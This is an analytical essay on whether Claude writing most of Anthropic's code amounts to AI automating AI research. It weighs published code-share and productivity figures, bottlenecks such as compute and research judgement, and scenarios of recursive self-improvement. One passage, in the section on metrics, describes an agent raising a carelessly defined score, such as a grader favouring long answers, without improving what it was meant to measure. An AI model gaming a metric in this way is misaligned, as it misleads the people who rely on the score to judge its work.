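# Whether Claude writing Anthropic's code amounts to AI automating AI research

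## What Anthropic said in February 2026 and what its figures count

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops and sells Claude, a family of large language models. On 3 February 2026 Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental products group, told the Cisco AI Summit that "Claude is now writing Claude". He said that for most products at Anthropic it was "effectively 100% just Claude writing". The company had built "scaffolds" around the model so that it could trust the result, according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*.

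Taken literally, the first remark describes an AI system building itself. The second is narrower, because Krieger was talking about products, meaning the applications and services that customers pay for. The language model inside those products consists of billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Somebody has to design that process. Programming is a large part of that work, and so is choosing which ideas to test, which experiments to run and how to allocate compute, the computing power used for training and experiments. Krieger's percentage doesn't include those choices or, strictly speaking, the training code. People disagree about whether Claude's programming means that AI is automating AI research, and much of the disagreement is about what the published numbers count.

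Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made a similar claim to Krieger's in January. A coding agent is a program that edits files, runs them, reads the errors and tries again. Cherny wrote on X that Claude had produced all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) on one day and 27 the day before. He put the share for the whole company at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports lower figures from an Anthropic spokesperson, between 70% and 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code. Even for Claude Code, then, the company's own figure a few days before the summit was short of "effectively 100%", though it was far above what other firms reported. Microsoft's chief executive had put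 his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* attributed to AI roughly 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted to the code-hosting site GitHub.

### A forecast and an early check

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. Krieger recalled at the summit that people thought the prediction was "crazy".

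Amodei had not said whose code he meant. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". That month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the prediction had not yet come true.

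Greenblatt read the prediction charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. He counted code of the kind that employees write or might have written, and only once they had merged it into a codebase that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, synthetic training data, and probably one-off scripts. By this measure, he estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of the code across the company and near 90% on a minority of teams. If all useful code counted, including scripts run only once, he put the share closer to 90%, though he thought this figure was hard to measure and depended heavily on what was included. He had no access to Anthropic's records and based his estimates on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with employees.

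Greenblatt also guessed that a true 90% would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, and certainly nowhere near ten times, because AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. For example, an engineer might write 100 lines a day by hand, then have Claude add 900 lines of charts, convenience tools and extra checks that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share would be 90%, but the engineer's useful output would grow only by the value of the extras, which may be small. Greenblatt added that the gain would be smaller still if staff were using Claude as much as they could to learn the tool or try out the company's own product.

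One reader of the post doubted this, arguing that good engineering teams answer for the quality of what they merge, so a 90% share of merged code should mean at least a fourfold gain. That is a fair argument against the idea that the extra code is bad. It is weaker against the idea that the code works but wouldn't have been worth a person's time to write, and Redwood Research had deliberately counted work that people would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt expected Amodei's 90% to take nine to fifteen months instead of three to six. He asked Anthropic to publish the number and the method in a formal document if it thought the number was important.

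### What counts as a line of Claude's code

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, put Claude's share of the company's merged code in May at more than 80%. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025. Greenblatt's estimate of 50% for October 2025 is close to what a straight line between those two points would give, which counts in its favor.

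Merging a change adds it to the shared codebase. An engineer or Claude edits a separate copy of the code and submits the edits as a pull request, which must pass tests and review before it can merge. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews code as well as writing it. An automated Claude reviewer, which Krieger called a "super tough grader", checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge.

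The 80% figure is Claude's share of lines merged to production, the code that runs the company's systems. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. In the same footnote, it gives two reasons to think 80% is too low. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of what it wrote, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software tools generated automatically, which people didn't write either. For example, if tools generated 10 of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 81 and people wrote 9, Claude's share would be 81% of all lines but 90% of the lines written by either Claude or people.

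Unimportant lines also push the count up because every line counts equally, and a wordy program scores higher than a concise one that does the same job. Nolan cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's complaint that models over-complicate code and leave behind dead code, which no longer does anything. Anthropic staff differ on quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

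Much of what researchers write is code to launch an experiment or plot a result, which they then throw away. The stricter, better-defined figure counts only merged code, so it leaves most of this out. The looser figure includes it, but nobody has published a method for that figure.

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, as reported by Montoro (2026) in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Montoro points out that the document doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits, or indicate how much of the code reaches production without human retouching. Anthropic also warns investors that several of its operating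 metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. A rise from over 80% in May to over 90% in September would fit the trend, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but a looser count would produce the same rise.

| Period | Claude's share | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines, whole company; outside estimate | Redwood Research |
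| October 2025 | nearer 90% than 50% | all useful code, including scripts run once; outside estimate | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | whole company, no method given | Nolan |
| February 2026 | "effectively 100%" | most products, no method given | ITPro |
| May 2026 | over 80% | lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| by June 2026 | 90% or more | scripts and experimental code included | Anthropic |
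| September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions", no definition given | Montoro |

### Eight times, then forty-five times

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much code is merged. If engineers merged half as much code as before and Claude wrote nearly all of it, the share would be just as high. Anthropic therefore also publishes a code output multiple, which is the amount of code merged per person now divided by the amount merged per person before AI agents.

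According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for someone to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026, as the models began to work alone for longer.

The essay uses inconsistent baselines. Its introduction compares the present with 2021 to 2025, but the passage with the measurements uses 2024, which is probably the comparison the company meant. Fortune (2026) reported the comparison as one with the years before 2025. Because output was flat in the early years, using 2024 or all the years before 2025 gives the same result, but including 2025 changes it. If output in 2025 had averaged twice the 2024 level, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024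 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be less than a sevenfold rise over that average.

The October filing has a much larger figure. Montoro reports that in the third quarter engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The baseline is the same as in the June essay, but the measure may not be. In that essay, Anthropic labelled its chart with code "contributed" per person while the text beside it referred to merged lines, so the company may use the two terms interchangeably. If so, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, after an eightfold rise over about a year and a half. Better models and larger teams of agents could explain the jump, but so could a change in what the company counts. A few people who each keep dozens of agents busy can also raise the average a lot while the typical engineer's output changes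 much less. Cherny's 27 pull requests in a day suggest how far the heaviest users had gone even in January. The June essay uses both "typical" and "on average" for its eightfold figure, so it is unclear which one the figure describes.

The shares and the multiples are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines in the spring, and engineers merged eight times as much as in 2024, the remaining 20% came to 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. People who mostly direct and review did not type all of that, so some of it must be the auto-generated code and the missed attributions, or else Claude's true share was well above 80%. The autumn figures are harder still to explain. With a multiple of 45 and a share of exactly 90%, the lines not credited to Claude would amount to 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Either the share was well above 90%, or the total includes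 a great deal of machine-made text that nobody composed, or the two figures measure different things. Anthropic has published too little to tell which.

Anthropic does not present either multiple as a productivity gain. It called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), the company noted in an amended filing of 2 November that the later figure measures the volume of code, not an equivalent improvement in engineering. Some of the extra code was useful, however. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years and that would otherwise not have been done. How much this speeds up research, as opposed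 to programming, depends on what else research involves.

### From an idea to a new model

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

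Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if most of its mathematical texts came late in training instead of being scattered throughout. Having that idea is research, and so is choosing it over the dozens of others she could have worked on that month.

She then designs an experiment, which is also research. A full training run costs far too much to test a hunch, so she plans to train small models of several sizes, each once with the old order of texts and once with the new, using the same texts and compute. She has to choose tests that would reveal better reasoning and decide beforehand how big a difference would convince her, since even two runs that differ only in their random starting point will get slightly different scores.

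The next step is engineering, and Claude writes most of the code for it. This step requires a change to the program that feeds text to the model, a check that the program doesn't drop or repeat documents, and scripts to start the runs and chart the scores. The change to the program would be merged and counted in the company's statistics, but the scripts might never be.

The next step is to ask for compute, which involves both engineering (fitting the runs onto the available chips) and research (deciding whether this experiment should get chips ahead of a colleague's). Where chips are scarce, that decision can matter more than any line of code in the project.

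The run itself is engineering work. Someone watches it, restarts it when hardware fails and finds out why it crashed. Anthropic describes one incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude worked through one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days.

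Suppose the scores show that the new order clearly helps the smallest models but hardly helps the largest. The benefit may fade with size, which would make the idea useless for a frontier model. The change may have a bug that appears only on long runs. Or the tests may be too easy for the larger models, leaving them no room to improve. Deciding between these explanations means interpreting the results, which is research, and a wrong interpretation wastes every step that follows from it.

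Finally, the company decides whether to put the change into the next big training run, pay for a larger test or drop the idea. This step is research again. Mistakes are also most expensive here, because a company trains few models at full scale and the effects of a bad change may not show until late.

Real projects move back and forth among these steps, and the person who writes the code is often the one who had the idea. Engineering also involves judgement. Anthropic's essay sorts tasks by how open-ended they are: a new employee is asked to repair a broken button, a more experienced one has to find out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them at choosing goals in both engineering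 and research. The ability to choose problems, experiments and ideas, and to tell which results to trust, is called research judgement, or research taste.

Krieger's statement concerns writing product code, but Anthropic makes broader claims elsewhere. Montoro reports from the October filing that Claude takes part in experiments, in producing and processing training data, in automated evaluations and safety audits, and in reviewing code. The company credits this cycle with improving its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. These tasks are much closer to research than writing product code is. However, taking part in an experiment can mean anything from launching a script to choosing what to test. Anthropic tries to capture this distinction with its R&D Automation Index. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of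 its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development by this measure.

### Recursive self-improvement and three answers

If AI systems took over every step on that path, they could design and build more capable successors, which would then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

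Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing the dangers of its models, sets a threshold short of full autonomy. According to TecStudio, Anthropic would cross it if an AI system could replace the company's entire research workforce at a competitive cost, or if automated research and engineering helped to double the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance. Making individual developers twice as productive would not be enough. A company could in principle meet the doubling condition while people still chose every research direction.

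A model that writes most of a company's code is far from one that builds its own successor, and people disagree about where Anthropic now stands between the two. Some hold that AI research is already being automated, since most of it is patient execution of a kind Claude now does well, and Claude's judgement is improving too. Others reply that writing code is not the same as doing research, and that a high share of Claude-written code is weak evidence of progress as long as people must pick the ideas and compute limits how many anyone can test. Still others focus on how much faster AI improves rather than on full automation, because the pace could change enormously with people still in charge of the work.

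## The view that AI research is already being automated

Some people argue that AI is already automating AI research because Claude now carries out tasks that others have specified well and does much of the work of figuring out how to reach a goal. They say most advances in AI come from patient work of these two kinds, so a company that has automated such work has automated much of what improves its models, even while people still choose the goals. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the fullest case for this view in their June 2026 essay for Anthropic, but others had made the claim earlier that year with less argument to support it.

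### Claims from early 2026

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and so was already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He said this feedback loop "has already started" and that one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one or two years. In the February podcast *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on the difference between lines written and productivity gained. Amodei agreed that the share of lines was "a very weak criterion". He guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. On those figures, the loop had started because each model helped a little with the next, but people still made most of the progress.

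Two days after Krieger's remarks at the Cisco summit, OpenAI made a similar claim about its own coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the model's training run, track patterns throughout training, and build tools for comparing its behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to find bugs and to adjust the number of chips to match traffic at launch.

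Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since some other software firms already used agents for deployment, debugging and handling test results. The criticism is fair about control, because OpenAI's account doesn't describe the model deciding what to build or how to train it. But the comparison with other firms understates the model's work on the training run. Few ordinary software firms need to find out why a model's training has gone wrong or how its behaviour has changed, and both tasks are part of AI research.

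Matt Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) brought the claim to a much larger audience, and the original version reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Shumer, who runs a start-up, wrote that he could now describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. In a passage that the blogger mickmel quotes in *AI is improving itself*, he argued that AI companies had deliberately made their models good at code first, because building AI takes a lot of code and a model that writes it can help build a better model. He may well be right about the companies' motives, but his own experience is of building apps on top of other firms' models, so it is evidence about programming and not about training models.

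There is also a technical reason to expect AI research to be easier to automate than other sciences. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) points out that AI experiments are carried out entirely in code, from writing training scripts to launching runs and recording measurements. A researcher can therefore connect a model that proposes ideas in ordinary language to an agent that tests them, without needing a laboratory.

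### From doing a task to choosing a goal

Favaro and Clark treat these kinds of work as stages that Anthropic's staff move through as they gain experience. Claude's share of the company's code is good evidence that it can do the first kind. For the second, they rely on success rates in Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where even the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

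Another Claude model judged each session, counting it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. That model may have been lenient. Staff also chose which problems to hand over, so some of the rise may come from people learning what to ask for. Still, leniency and selection alone can't easily explain a rise from roughly a quarter to three quarters. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which one of its researchers wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn, and the model devised a measure, applied it to all the session logs and wrote a report.

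A 76% success rate still leaves people plenty to do. If a project required solving five such problems in a row, and failures were independent, Claude would solve all five without correction only about a quarter of the time.

The second rung is also more secure in engineering than in research. According to Favaro and Clark, people doing engineering still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, their claim covers only experiments that someone has already specified, although in one demonstration project a team of agents designed every experiment. The difference matters because work below the top rung also requires judgement. Somebody running an experiment has to decide, for example, whether to keep going after a third disappointing result. Favaro and Clark accept this, and they list recognising dead ends and choosing goals among the things people still do better.

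### Whether most progress comes from execution

Even if Claude did all the execution, it might not have produced most of the progress, because an idea that takes an afternoon can contribute more than a year of debugging.

Favaro and Clark reply that such ideas are rare and arrive years apart. Their two examples are the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text). Between such ideas, developers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Clark had made the same case in May in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not have to, because the field mostly advances through "meat and potatoes" engineering. Much of the rest consists of rerunning known experiments with different settings, and a computer can search through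 settings too. He expected uncreative systems to improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones would. He also said it was unclear how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI could automate.

The best test of this argument comes from a study with a different purpose. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked which innovations had made language models cheaper to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, measured how much compute each one saved, and extrapolated to the budgets of 2023. Where they couldn't run a test, they used published estimates or calculation. Altogether they could account for a 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach a given performance:

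| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older design, to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better split of compute between model size and training text ("Chinchilla scaling") | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller innovations together | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The Transformer's share, for example, is log 352 ÷ log 3,360, or about 0.72. Two changes in eleven years thus outweighed everything else combined. Mixture-of-experts, one of Favaro and Clark's two breakthroughs, contributed a gain of only about a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend more on finding new architectures than on refining old ones. Favaro and Clark argue nearly the opposite.

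These results count against the argument, but less than they seem to from the percentages alone. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the small experiments it was about eightfold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and it reaches the hundreds only by extrapolation to budgets like those of 2023. The idea produced so large a gain only because engineers spent years building ever larger training runs, which is the cycle of scaling and fixing that Favaro and Clark describe. It makes little sense to credit the whole 352-fold gain to the idea or to the execution, since most of it would disappear if either were missing.

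The second-largest item, Chinchilla scaling, is also hard to classify. It was a correction to earlier advice on how to spend compute, not a new architecture. The earlier advice rested partly on models that were too small, and the correction came from more careful experiments of a kind that Claude could probably run today. But somebody first had to suspect that the accepted result was wrong, and that takes research judgement.

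The study is also limited in scope. Its largest models had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It includes no experiments on training data and doesn't cover the recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Data may matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design since 2019 with improvements in training text, and found that the text had the larger effect. Collecting and filtering text is patient work, which supports Favaro and Clark's view, although Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude that most of the period's progress was just data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that a few changes whose benefits grow with compute may explain much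 of the measured efficiency gain.

An earlier estimate for the same eleven years put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues cannot explain. Even if all of that factor came from better data and other incremental work, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling would still make up about seven tenths of the total.

AI progress has come from more compute as well as greater efficiency. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold over roughly a decade, while efficiency improved about 22,000-fold. This fits Favaro and Clark's remark that large-scale progress is mostly a matter of tools and resources. But the extra compute came from buying chips, which Claude's programming doesn't automate.

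The inference from "most work is execution" to "most progress comes from execution" is therefore stronger over short periods than long ones. Scaling models, fixing bugs and cleaning data may account for nearly all of a company's improvement in a year without a new architecture, and automating them would matter a great deal. But over the decade to 2023, a few ideas made the rest of the work far more productive.

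### If Claude never acquires research judgement

In the more conservative of Favaro and Clark's two readings of their evidence, Claude never becomes good at choosing what to do. People then spend most of their time setting directions, which used to be a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude handles the rest, so each person directs far more work than before. One Anthropic employee said that people currently have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster.

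Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including five spent deciding what to do. If Claude takes over the other 95, the same person could direct up to 20 projects in the time that one used to take. The real gain would be smaller because all 20 projects need chips, someone has to check the results, and the twentieth-best idea is usually less promising than the best. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck and that staff have many more ideas than they can pursue. Research staff polled in March estimated that their output had increased about fourfold, which the company thinks is somewhat too high.

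Favaro and Clark maintain that even this reading implies "compounding acceleration". It does imply acceleration, but it is doubtful that the acceleration would compound. Once Claude does all 95 hours, a better Claude has no more to take over, and the limit stays at 20 until people need less than five hours per project. Better models could help reduce those five hours by summarising results or weeding out weak ideas, but they would then be doing part of the judging, which this reading assumes they never learn to do.

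### If judgement is one more skill

In the bolder reading, research taste is another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Favaro and Clark compare it to explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, all of which once looked like weak points for models. They also point to early signs that Claude is getting better at suggesting the next step in a research session. Shumer had gone further in February, writing that the newest model seemed to him to have something like judgement, or taste.

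One weakness in the comparison with jokes is that research gives developers far fewer verdicts to train on, and those verdicts arrive late. A person can tell in seconds whether a model has explained a joke, so developers can easily collect thousands of verdicts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt concerned work that is hard to verify, such as basic scientific discovery, though he added that skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to other kinds of task. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey published in May, concludes that execution is improving faster than the judgement needed to decide what to execute. That is compatible with the bolder reading, since judgement may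 still be improving, only more slowly.

Trying many ideas could partly replace judgement. The system in *Continually self-improving AI* generates research ideas, runs them automatically and uses the results to guide the next round. This is practical when each trial is cheap, which usually means using small models. But the most valuable ideas may look unimpressive in small models, as the Transformer's growing advantage suggests, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some might even do harm at small scale before helping at large scale. A search limited to small models could therefore discard an idea as valuable as the Transformer. Testing every idea at full size would cost too much, so a person or a model has to choose which ones to test.

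*TasteVal* (October 2026) tests how well a model designs and interprets experiments, separately from how well it programs, by having another agent carry out the experiments. In June, Favaro and Clark called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the judgement that people still supply.

### Three futures

The three futures Favaro and Clark describe reflect that uncertainty. In the first, progress stalls, either because good judgement doesn't come from more data and compute or because chips and electricity run short. Companies would still gain for years from putting today's models to use. Favaro and Clark think this future is unlikely, because no capability they can measure has levelled off yet.

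In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people set the directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark think things are probably heading this way, at a pace limited by whichever parts of the process haven't sped up.

The third is full recursive self-improvement, which Favaro and Clark do not regard as inevitable. Compute would largely set the pace, and people would move mostly into oversight. They are least certain whether AI systems would remain safe as each generation built the next. Clark had earlier estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

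Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that by August, leading developers were saying the technology had reached the point where machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Taken literally, that claim requires only a small speedup, and the 15% to 20% speedup Amodei described in February would already have been enough.

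## The view that writing code is not doing research

Most people who hold this view accept that Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code but doubt that this reveals much about research. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, argues in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, not that it is "a great leap". The Chinese business site Huxiu argued in *Anthropic万字爆火长文的三个判断，以及一个值得警惕的阳谋* (2026) that 80% of the code is not 80% of the research and development, because people still choose the direction and judge the results. Boris Cherny himself made a similar point within two weeks of Krieger's remarks, when he explained why Anthropic was still hiring developers. He said that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build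 next, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted.

Four independent arguments support this view. Researchers use code to test ideas that come from elsewhere. People still set the goal and decide what counts as success. The chips needed for experiments are scarce, so choosing the right experiment matters more than coding it quickly. And AI does best where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible in much research.

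### Where ideas come from

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the fullest case for this view in *Lossy self-improvement* in March 2026. He thinks coding agents have already transformed his field, but that the "core currency of researchers" is still intuition and managing complexity. He expects agents to automate engineering first, which is happening now, and then basic model research, such as choosing settings, running minor experiments and perhaps picking architectures. He sees no simple third step in which they discover something as new as reasoning models were.

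Lambert saw a similar promise fail during his PhD, between 2017 and 2022, when there was immense excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs and settings automatically. It never changed his job. The parallel is imperfect, because AutoML mostly searched through options that people had laid out in advance, whereas an agent can write new code and read the results. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did.

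In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive. The parts of the work where the model's judgement is weaker, or where it can't check its own work, slow down the rest.

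Suppose one in every 50 ideas that a team tests turns out to be useful. If Claude halves the time each test takes, the team will find useful ideas up to twice as often, but still only one in 50 of the ideas it tests will be useful. Raising that share to one in 25 would take better judgement about which ideas to test.

Still, twice as many useful ideas a year is a large gain, however it comes about. Some ideas also come from tests, since a strange result often suggests what to try next. Lambert calls the rate and scale of experimentation "the fundamental units of progress", and he expects agents to raise both. His argument is a good reason not to treat Claude's share of the code as its share of the research, but it does little to show that the code is unimportant.

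Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, also thinks new ideas are what is missing. In February he replied to Shumer's essay, not to Krieger, telling Business Insider that Shumer hadn't grappled with the limits of current models (interview reposted as Climateer Invest's *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'*, 2026). By April he was calling Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" (large language model), according to Grande AI Hub's *Marcus Calls Claude Code the Biggest Advance Since LLMs* (2026). He partly credited the conventional program that surrounds the model and follows fixed rules. One leaked file from that program had 3,167 lines and 486 branch points.

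In June, Marcus answered Anthropic's essay with a post titled "No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog". According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an AI-generated summary of the post, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) will take fundamentally new ideas, beyond optimising code and scaling up. He may be right, but AI could automate a lot of research without being generally intelligent. His April argument also supports the opposing view, because if a few thousand lines of ordinary code around the model made such a difference, improving those lines is programming, and Claude already writes most of Claude Code.

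### Who decides what counts as better

Anthropic agrees that people still supply the goals. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June article on the reaction to Anthropic's essay, notes that this is far from agents managing the whole effort. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. For now, the natural answer is Claude and Anthropic's staff together.

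Cindy Wu made the argument in terms of metrics in a post on X, which Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). An agent can raise a score only after somebody has defined it, and if the definition is careless, the agent can raise the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wu thinks turning fuzzy concepts into measures that resist such gaming is "most of the game" in building general AI.

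For example, suppose a company wants a model that is more useful to chemists. Someone writes 500 chemistry questions and has a second model grade the answers. Claude can work all night to raise the score. If the grader gives long answers higher marks, the score may go up mainly because the answers get longer, and chemists will be no better off. Noticing this requires a person who knows what the test was for.

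Lambert finds the same gap in the most basic measure, the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Developers can expect the loss to keep falling as models grow, but they can't count on each fall making a model more valuable to users. The later stages of training are harder to score. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty there to gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers watch many measures at once, and he considers that a very different skill from improving one.

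Patel replies that AI research has plenty of good measures. They include loss on text that a model hasn't seen, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that a narrow measure can lead to a general advance, as when researchers invented the Transformer to beat earlier systems at translation and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

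The history supports Patel, but some of his measures take far more work to apply than others. Checking the loss is quick once a model exists, but to use the relativity test, a company would have to train a new model on old texts for every idea it wanted to compare. Someone also has to pick the measure and notice when it stops working. That might take a person only an afternoon, and an agent could then work towards the measure for months. So people can remain necessary to the research while doing only a small part of it.

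### Scarce chips

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, responded to Anthropic's June essay by pointing to "data and compute bottlenecks". The compute bottleneck limits how much faster coding can speed up a project. Suppose an experiment takes seven days to code and ten days to run. If Claude cuts the coding to one day, the project takes 11 days instead of 17, making it about 1.5 times faster. If Claude makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over ten days, making it only about 1.7 times faster.

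This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*) times faster. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, apply it to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that suit AI would speed up overall progress only slightly.

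If the run in the example had taken one day instead of ten, the same hundredfold gain in coding speed would have made the project more than seven times faster. The argument is therefore strong for large training runs but weak for quick tests on small models.

Faster coding can also lengthen the queue for chips, since every team now has more experiments ready to run. Customers need chips too. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought in February that compute was already the main limit on Anthropic's growth. Lambert expects company leaders to keep deciding who gets the chips. He writes that the improvements agents have made so far used less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that companies will set aside billions of dollars' worth of compute for models to run experiments from start to finish.

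Adding more agents doesn't solve this. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents. Some people can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to suggest similar solutions, so each additional agent adds less.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in AI's capabilities. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. This argument is more convincing for hospitals than for Anthropic, which can start an experiment without a regulator's approval and has strong reasons to reorganise quickly. Lambert's narrower point about who controls the chips is more relevant inside an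 AI company.

Code can save compute, which is a good answer to the whole argument. If Claude rewrites a program so that the same chips complete twice as many runs, the company gains as much as it would from doubling the chips it uses for those experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies already use agents productively for this work, because anyone can measure whether a program has become faster. Such savings are worth more when chips are scarce. But somebody must still choose which experiments get the freed capacity.

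### Work that a program can check

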